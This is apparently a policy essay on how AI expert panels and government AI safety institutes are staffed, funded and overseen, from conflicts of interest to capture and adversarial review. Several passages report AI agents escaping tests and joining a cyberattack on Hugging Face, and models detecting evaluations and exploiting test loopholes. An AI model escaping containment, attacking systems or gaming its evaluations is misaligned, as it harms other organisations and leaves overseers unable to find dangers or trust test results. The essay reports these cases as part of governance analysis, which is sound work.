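The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted a much stricter approach. Its letter to the Commission, written a month before the draft appeared, argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It said that officials in such a field cannot manage conflicts of interest and have to eliminate them. It suggested that experts with conflicts could sit on the Advisory Forum instead. It also warned that companies would successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial.

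The letter is less convincing on whether enough independent experts exist. It quotes an American official who said truly neutral academic experts were increasingly rare, but tells the Commission it will have no difficulty finding them. The letter's legal warning is more convincing. Under *D&A Pharma*, an EU agency must exclude any legitimate doubt about an expert's bias, which is stricter than requiring that the expert have no job or contract with a provider. A company facing a fine could challenge it by pointing to a panel member who owns shares in a rival.

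The evidence from the FDA offers some support for the narrower rule. Favourable votes there were most strongly linked to having a seat on the sponsor's advisory board, and a member of the AI panel could hardly hold a paid seat of this kind. Research grants are a harder case, because a whole department can come to share its funder's outlook without anyone having a personal contract. Funding can also give researchers a reason to find dangers, for example when their institute depends on grants for preventing AI disasters, and the rule does not cover that tie.

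### The Advisory Forum

Interest groups sit on a separate body, the Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day as the panel. It has 174 members, according to PulseAugur's *EU AI Act establishes expert panels and releases content labeling code*. They come from companies, civil society and universities. Standards bodies and EU agencies such as the Agency for Fundamental Rights have permanent seats (the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). The Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board on the AI Act in general, but it cannot issue qualified alerts.

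Members of the AI Act Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the digital rights group CDT Europe, represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes, of the Portuguese software company Starkdata, represents commercial ones. The members then split into groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents.

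Separating the Scientific Panel from the Forum largely solves the problem Brickman saw in older European committees, whose opinions mixed science with bargaining. But it also means the scientists hear less from people who might change their minds, as speakers at a public meeting seem to have changed the minds of the American panel on sulphites. The Scientific Panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, attended the Forum's November meeting to describe the panel's work. It would be more useful for the panel to show the Forum its draft opinions.

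The panel also engages with outsiders through hearings. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asked that the Regulation require each hearing's agenda and minutes to be published within two weeks. The final text requires only that the participation and conclusions be published "without undue delay", so the public may not learn what participants said.

### From appointment to the first inquiries

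The panel started late. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime. However, the Commission called for members only in June 2025 (European Commission, 2025, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*) and did not appoint them until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten of the twelve months before enforcement could begin.

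On 29 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

That summer, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human help, had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations' computers. In the best-known case, about 700 agents running on OpenAI models joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss the incidents. The members also considered whether people can still monitor new models and how far AI is starting to improve itself.

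It is unclear how much the panel influenced the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported five days later. According to Báo Mới's *OpenAI và Anthropic phải giải trình về sự cố an ninh mạng*, the AI Office had found the companies' published accounts insufficient. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the office was following the panel's advice when it asked for information. But the subjects the article lists match those of the August requests, which went out six weeks before the special meeting.

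The panel's role in the next round is clearer. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions, some of them contributed by panel members, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to report every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether each case had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, a subject of the October meeting.

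According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission was asking new questions because it lacked an overall picture of the incidents and had learned of some from the press, even though the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A regulator that depends on a company for information is in an even weaker position if the company lacks it too.

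The panel held its second regular meeting, the first held in person, on 23 November, almost six months after its appointment. The AI Office told members about its enforcement work and invited them to suggest topics. Members were still discussing the scope of their first projects, on testing methods, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The Commission does not mention any qualified alert in its accounts of the panel's work.

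An alert about the summer's incidents would have added little because the AI Office already knew about them. Alerts matter most when the office has missed a danger or would prefer not to pursue it. So far, the panel has been more useful for raising good questions, which did not require a vote of 31 members.

The inquiry also depends on a legal question that the panel cannot answer. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model's release and the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official told journalists that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If judges reject this interpretation, an alert about an unreleased model might lead to no action, even though a warning would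 often be most useful before release.

Even for released models, the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained about this in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about, for example, test results and the computing power used. The AI Office needs its own second source of information, like the notifications EFSA receives from laboratories.

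### The International AI Safety Report

After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned Bengio to chair an international report on the science of AI safety. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026. It summarises research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI but makes no specific policy recommendations.

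Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU. Panel members comment on a draft, as do senior researchers, civil society groups and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The team of more than 30 writers has full discretion over the text and uses these comments where it thinks appropriate. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text.

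The panel here only advises and an independent chair decides, whereas at EFSA the panel votes on the opinion. A government can therefore object to a finding but cannot remove it, and a company can point out an error without getting a vote. This also makes it possible to write a long report in about a year.

The drawback is that a great deal depends on one person, which was the campaign groups' objection to the EU's chief scientific adviser. Bengio is well known for his warnings about AI, and someone less worried might have chosen different writers. The panel's procedures offer some protection. According to the British government's page on them, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the report should explain where and why experts disagree, and it can note dissenting views if efforts to reach a consensus fail. The secretariat adds little independence, since it is divided between Britain's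 AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works. But nobody has to act on the report, so its independence matters less than that of a committee whose votes decide what insurers pay for.

Bengio and colleagues write in the report that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. This matters for every expert panel in the field, because a company could disclose every result it has and still mislead the experts unintentionally. Disclosure rules like EFSA's would not solve this problem, because they only help when someone knows the right answer and withholds it.

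### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom governments appointed from a shortlist drawn up by the Secretary-General. It first met in March 2026. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner. Oweke, who has represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the negotiations that led to the panel in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel and more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance from the panel. Yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and the EU's rule would presumably exclude all four.

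The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs of the UN's AI panel have to write its detailed rules because governments could not agree on them. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), member governments jointly set the rules and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. The UN's AI panel reports every year and can publish shorter briefs in between, with less review. It has little choice but to work faster, because a seven-year assessment of AI that began in 2019 would be coming out only now.

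Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticized the panel's preliminary report. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel warns about developers assessing the safety of their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Their examples are benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling. They say the panel should explain how it corrects for the source of such evidence.

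The criticism is fair, although "close to developers" can describe very different relationships. The best-known estimates of doubling times come from METR, a non-profit that runs its own tests but often depends on developers for early access to models. EFSA's panels also rely mainly on company studies, but the UN panel, unlike EFSA, cannot demand anything from a company. The UN panel could at least state who produced each piece of evidence and whether anyone else has checked it. Benbrook's count of company and published studies on glyphosate showed how informative such details can be.

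Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel has not published its members' interests. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests, and the IPCC keeps its disclosure forms confidential but has a committee that reviews them. The researchers say that none of this is evidence of capture. They are not hostile to the idea of a UN panel, since Dignum served on the UN body that recommended it.

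Their most important complaint may be about disagreement. The preliminary report presents a broad consensus and adds only that "no member endorses every point". Forty experts from different fields and regions must disagree about a good deal, but readers cannot tell what. EFSA publishes minority opinions, so the new panel is less open about disagreement than an older committee. The AI Act's Scientific Panel could also leave out its members' disagreements, because its Regulation does not mention minority opinions either.

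Tucker and colleagues also ask why the panel gave so much space to catastrophic risks and so little to the harms of existing systems. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped subjects such as bias and privacy from its second edition, partly because other assessments, including the UN panel's, would cover them. If the UN panel treats these subjects only briefly, neither body will examine them thoroughly, a consequence that Tucker and colleagues do not mention.

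| | EU Scientific Panel | Safety Report's advisory panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | Nominees of over 30 countries and organisations | 40 |
| Who chooses them | Commission, after an open call | Governments and international organisations | Governments, from the Secretary-General's shortlist |
| Who decides the text | The members | The writers and the chair | The members, under rules their leaders write |
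| Power to get company files | Through the AI Office, which can refuse | None | None |
| Role of AI company staff | Barred from membership | Comment on drafts | Some are members |

### The same experts on several panels

Ten of the 60 members of the EU's Scientific Panel had a role in the Safety Report. Bengio chairs the report and also co-chairs the UN panel. Maksym Andriushchenko, Fredrik Heintz and Charlotte Stix worked on the 2026 report as writers or senior advisers, and six other members, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, reviewed it informally.

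Some overlap is normal in a young field and helps the bodies learn from each other, but it makes their agreement less informative. If three panels each had a 20 per cent chance of missing a danger, all three would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time if they judged independently, but 20 per cent of the time if their members all reasoned alike. The real figure would be between these, probably nearer the lower end for the members as a whole, since 50 of the EU panel's 60 members had no listed role in the Safety Report. But the overlap is greatest among the panels' leaders, who have the most influence over what the others discuss.

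## Government AI safety institutes and who oversees them

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test and study advanced AI, usually without power to license, forbid or fine. They produce some of their own evidence, whereas the expert panels on AI mostly read evidence produced by others. Britain set up the first institute in November 2023, and ten other countries have followed, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). An institute's full-time technical staff can check a company's claims by running its models, which a committee of part-time professors can't do. But the company has to give them access, and few outsiders can check the institute's own work.

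### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the government's science department. No act of Parliament created it, so ministers can change its mandate or close it without new legislation. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), assigned it to test advanced models, do safety research, and share information with other governments, companies and the public. The document also said that the institute is not a regulator, will not declare any system safe and is not responsible for decisions to release one.

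In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The 2023 plan had listed biased outputs among the things to test, so ministers were able to remove a category of harm from the institute's work just by announcing the change.

AISI is well funded by the standards of such bodies. The Associated Press, in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, reports that the American equivalent has a budget of about $10 million a year, one-eighth of AISI's, which implies about $80 million for AISI. In October 2026 the British government promised another £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit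 it with attracting good people despite paying less than companies do. They also say its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

Companies give AISI access voluntarily, an arrangement that proved fragile in September 2026. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them, as Politico reported and a British official confirmed to Bloomberg. An American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems first. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* also reports that Anthropic had not given AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to some American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute still had early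 access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Access returned after 17 days. Testers have often had only days or weeks with a model before its release, so a gap of that length could cover the whole period. The official explanation was unrelated to AISI's findings or conduct. The institute therefore depends on the goodwill of both the developers and their home government.

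### The American centre

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*).

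In autumn 2026 the US office changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research. Like the British agriculture ministry during the BSE epidemic, the office is supposed to both help an industry and find fault with its products, and those two jobs can conflict.

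The centre's director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to an Associated Press report carried in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

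According to the same report, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. The claim that it has stopped publishing seems too sweeping. NIST's news list includes new guidance, under the centre's latest name, on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing. It also has an item on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August. Earlier in the year, the centre published an evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It may mainly have stopped publishing reports on American models. If so, it is telling the public about the weaknesses of foreign models while saying little about the ones most Americans use.

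With so little money, the centre relies on partners. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, which it developed through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Government agencies are meant to use it to judge models. Meta, which develops such models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. Someone without ties to a developer should therefore check DualChem, though Meta's stake doesn't make it a bad test.

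Singapore based its AI safety institute at Nanyang Technological University rather than in a ministry. This gives the researchers some distance from ministers, although the government still pays for the work.

### The case that developers have captured them

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews about industry influence on American AI policy in January and February 2024, when the British and American institutes were a few months old. The interviewees came from Congress, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most did not think that developers had captured American policy, though many worried about how much influence developers had. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, whereas Stigler's concern was strict rules that keep out competitors.

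| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, so that policymakers consider some questions and not others | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status, when officials defer to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The interviewers showed people a list of channels before asking which mattered, so the numbers partly reflect the list. They also don't measure how well each channel works. The interviews are most useful as a record of what informed outsiders expected before either institute changed its name.

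The institutes are exposed to informational capture in particular, because they need things only developers can give them. Suppose a company releases four models a year, and an institute's director thinks that if the institute publishes a harsh report on one, there is a 25 per cent chance the company will withhold the next four from testing. By publishing, the institute would lose one test on average. Toning down the report to keep that test might seem reasonable, and the same reasoning would apply to the next harsh report. A conscientious director could end up never publishing a harsh report, even if nobody had made a threat.

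People also move between the institutes and the companies. Geoffrey Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded AISI, took advisory roles at Anthropic and Microsoft the same year and said he would give the pay to charity. Few people outside the companies know how to test an advanced model, so an institute that refused to hire former employees would be less competent. The prospect of a future job at a company is probably more worrying than past employment there, because an official can hope for a job without declaring anything.

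The British government also has a financial reason not to quarrel with OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models to support British work on biological threats, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The government is spending £100 million on a new laboratory and £65 million on surveillance and medical countermeasures. The credits are not for AISI and cost the companies less than their face value, but the government has built its biosecurity programme around them.

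None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, which requires evidence that an industry deliberately caused policy to shift towards its own interests. The American centre did move from safety towards innovation, but the administration behind the change was openly hostile to regulating AI, and OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might have selfish reasons to ask for this, such as hoping that federal testing would replace stricter state laws, but a request for a stronger examiner fits poorly with a claim of capture. Political control is the better documented danger in Washington, as with the vaccine committee ACIP.

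There is also direct evidence that AISI is willing to displease developers. In September 2026 it published unfavourable findings about a leading American model that the developer had given it early access to. Two months later its directors warned the prime minister about the whole industry in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

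The report on a named model is stronger evidence of independence than a general warning. A general warning does little harm to a developer when some developers are giving similar warnings themselves, whereas bad results for one product help its competitors. Even so, outsiders see only what an institute publishes, so they can't tell whether it softened or dropped other findings. AISI could make this easier to judge by listing each model it asked to test, whether the company agreed, and whether AISI published the results. This list would serve some of the same purposes as EFSA's register of company studies.

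### What a challenger would need

Adversarial oversight of an institute would need a decision that someone can challenge, a public record of the evidence and reasons, opponents with access to the evidence, and a forum that can judge the dispute. OSHA's benzene rule had all four. The table compares that rule with the institutes and with the EU's AI Office, which has enforcement powers.

| | Decision to challenge | Public record | Opponents with access | Forum |
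|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA on benzene | A legal exposure limit | Studies, comments and testimony | Companies and unions | Federal courts |
| UK institute | None | What the government chooses to publish | None by right | Parliament can ask questions |
| US centre | None in most cases | Guidance and some evaluations | None by right | Congress can ask questions |
| EU AI Office | A fine or an order about a model | Partial, because company files are confidential | Mainly the company | EU courts |

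The lack of a public decision matters most, because the other requirements tend to follow from one. An American court normally reviews only final actions that have legal consequences, and a test report usually has none. The developer decides whether to release the model. On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. The delay may be too short or unnecessary, but because no public body made the decision, nobody had to publish the reasons for it and nobody can appeal against it.

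A test can have legal consequences when another agency relies on it. The American centre has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the government, evaluate models for a federal AI platform (NIST). If the agency rejected a model because of a bad result, the developer might be able to challenge both the rejection and the test. A citizen who thought the test was too easy probably could not challenge it, as in European food and medicines law.

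Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a similar list to assess accountability, requiring that an overseer be able to see what is happening, demand a justification and impose consequences. Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI and gives the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices the top rating for accountability. The FDA publishes summaries of its decisions, holds public committee meetings and can order recalls. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, but none used generative AI, so its rating is based on overseeing much simpler systems than those AISI tests. The ratings are also one person's judgement, and Rost presents the patterns in them only as hypotheses.

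He argues that disclosure stops working for the most advanced systems because models can recognise when someone is testing them, as the *International AI Safety Report* also warned. Such a model could mislead an opponent with full access as easily as the institute. Disclosure can still be useful, because the company already has records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, and these would be harder to dismiss than test results.

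### Secrecy and speed

The British government argued in 2023 that only governments can run tests related to national security, since these require very sensitive knowledge. The argument has merit, because a full account of how a model helps someone make a weapon would help others make one. But secrecy also makes the testers' mistakes harder to find. OSHA had to correct its exposure figures for benzene because opponents could examine them. If AISI misjudged how much a model helps an untrained person in a laboratory, only people with security clearance, most of whom work for the same government, could find out.

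British courts have partly solved a similar problem. Since 1997 the government has been able to use secret evidence in some deportation cases. The person facing deportation cannot see it, but a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, can read it and argue against the government. Special advocates have often complained, mainly because they can hardly communicate with the person they represent once they have seen the evidence. This would matter less in a dispute about an AI model, where a scientist with security clearance could examine the method without instructions from anyone.

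The slowness of courts is a harder problem. AI Security Institute researchers found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lawsuit over ACIP took about eight months from the first complaint to the first order, which was quick for an American case. If a judge took that long to restrict a dangerous closed model, an open-weight model with similar abilities might already be available.

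Adversarial challenges that take as long as American rulemaking cannot control the release of a particular model. They could still work for longer-lasting decisions, such as how institutes test models, what companies must disclose, or what counts as an unacceptable result. A year-long argument about a testing method is still useful for every later model. To challenge a single release, opponents would have to be in place, with clearance and access, before testing starts.

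### The challenges that exist

Legislators have been the most active challengers so far. De Zoete's letter about Mythos 5.1 put AISI's loss of access on the record before Politico reported the White House's request. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that AISI's experts believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. His office said he had asked AISI to publish its letter that afternoon (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). This was an unusually open way to treat scientific advice, but it depended on the prime minister, who agreed with the warning and wanted it to support his plan for an international agreement. He might not have asked AISI to publish a less welcome letter.

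Congress has asked why the centre's reports stopped, and Senator Josh Hawley has opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Congressional committees can compel testimony and documents, but they don't have staff who can test a model.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more of the powers that adversarial oversight requires. It can demand documents, bring a case and seek an order that a company can fight in court. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. However, its general powers cover deceptive and unfair business practices, so it could more easily punish a company for misleading customers about safety than for releasing a dangerous model that it had described honestly. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the leaders of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, whose task is to keep America ahead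 in the technology (Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). He may find it hard to pursue that aim while policing the same companies.

Most of the other new checks involve auditors. Illinois has an audit law, and California has provided for a registry of auditors. In the White House accord of 29 September, leading technology companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The accord is voluntary, and the question is narrow, since a system that is very good at breaking into computers may be doing what its designers intended.

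Scott Kupor, another leader of the Super Intelligence Force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify the results and take enforcement action. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying that the government will not simply wait for companies to report on themselves. Officials could check the results under his proposal, but reporting them to a board would not make them public. Directors also have a duty to protect the company, which may make them reluctant to release bad news.

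The most important questions about an audit are who chooses the auditor and who pays. Good evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Those auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists tested new rules from the regulator on a random half of the factories. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. The auditors then reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The dangers of an AI model are harder to measure than smoke, so AI auditors would have more room to be lenient without lying, which makes it more important that the developer doesn't choose them.

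The EU has gone further than the White House accord. Under its 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. Exceptions apply if, for example, a model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. The company picks the evaluator, but when the AI Office tests a model itself, it can demand access and appoint independent experts to do the work, including members of its Scientific Panel.

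Britain may move in this direction. Burnham wants other countries to adopt four principles, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. For now, Burnham is only asking companies to cooperate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like AISI to help build a British industry of private evaluators, with a national accreditation body certifying the firms. With more evaluators, a failure at AISI would matter less. But if AISI's success came to depend on the industry's growth, it might be slower to admit when the industry's methods don't work.

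### Designs that combine the two models

Governments could combine several features of a trusted institute and open contest. These features differ a good deal in cost and in the problems they would fix.

A legal right of access would do the most to reduce informational capture, because a director would no longer have to wonder whether a harsh report would lose the institute its next test. The right should cover the company's own test results and incident records as well as the model, because an institute with only the model must look for problems without the kind of clue that mattered in Block and colleagues' experiment. Companies might respond by giving only the minimum the law requires and sending every question through their lawyers, so an institute could lose some of the informal help it gets today.

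A British law would also have limited reach. It could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then delay its British release. If the US government told an American company to withhold a model, the company would have to disobey one of the two governments. A legal right of access would therefore protect AISI better against a reluctant developer than against a repeat of September's request.

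An institute could put Dewatripont and Tirole's idea into practice by funding opposing reviewers. Before it finished a report, one small team would argue that it had underestimated the danger and another that it had exaggerated it. If both teams together cost $200,000 per model, reviewing ten models a year would cost $2 million, which is 2.5 per cent of AISI's budget but a fifth of the American centre's. Secrecy would not rule this out, because the reviewers could have security clearance, and they could work during testing.

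Finding reviewers who think differently would be the hard part, because the same few specialists move between companies, institutes and non-profit testers. Many of them use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, which other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted. A shared tool saves money and makes results easier to compare. But if it has a flaw, opposing teams that both use it could miss the same danger, so at least one team should have to use its own methods.

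Publishing dissents would take almost no extra work. EFSA already publishes its panels' minority opinions, while civil servants normally present a single position. In their letter, AISI's directors described their belief about the loss of control as highly uncertain. Readers can't tell whether everyone at the institute was unsure, or whether half the staff were convinced and the other half thought the idea far-fetched. These two situations would justify different responses from a prime minister. However, a developer would quote the most reassuring paragraph of a dissent in public argument, and staff who hope to work for a developer might be tempted to write that paragraph. Both risks are reasons to require dissenters to give their evidence, and they apply equally to the majority's opinion.

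A duty to answer advice in writing would partly make up for the lack of a decision. A developer that received a warning from an institute could have, say, 14 days to state publicly whether it accepted the finding and what it had changed, leaving out dangerous details. Ministers could have the same duty when an institute recommended action. British governments already aim to reply to parliamentary committee reports within two months, though the replies are often bland. American agencies give fuller answers to comments on proposed rules because judges can annul a rule if the answer is poor. Without such a penalty, a written answer mainly creates a record, but records can matter later, as the outside panel's criticism of EPA's glyphosate assessment did in court.

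As the ACIP dismissals showed, fixed terms would protect an institute's leaders only if the government could not dismiss them early. Protection from early dismissal may be hard to secure in the United States after the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Braidwood*. A centre that only advises might be easier to protect than a panel whose votes bind insurers, but a president could still cut its budget or ask its staff to report elsewhere.

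Britain could model AISI on the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the official economic forecasts. Parliament created the office by statute in 2011 and gave it a legal right to the government information it needs. Its leading members serve five-year terms, and the chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss them. The office has no power to set taxes or spending, and chancellors of both main parties have had to accept forecasts they disliked. Giving AISI the same status would require one act of Parliament, but its right to information would have to extend to private companies, most of them American.
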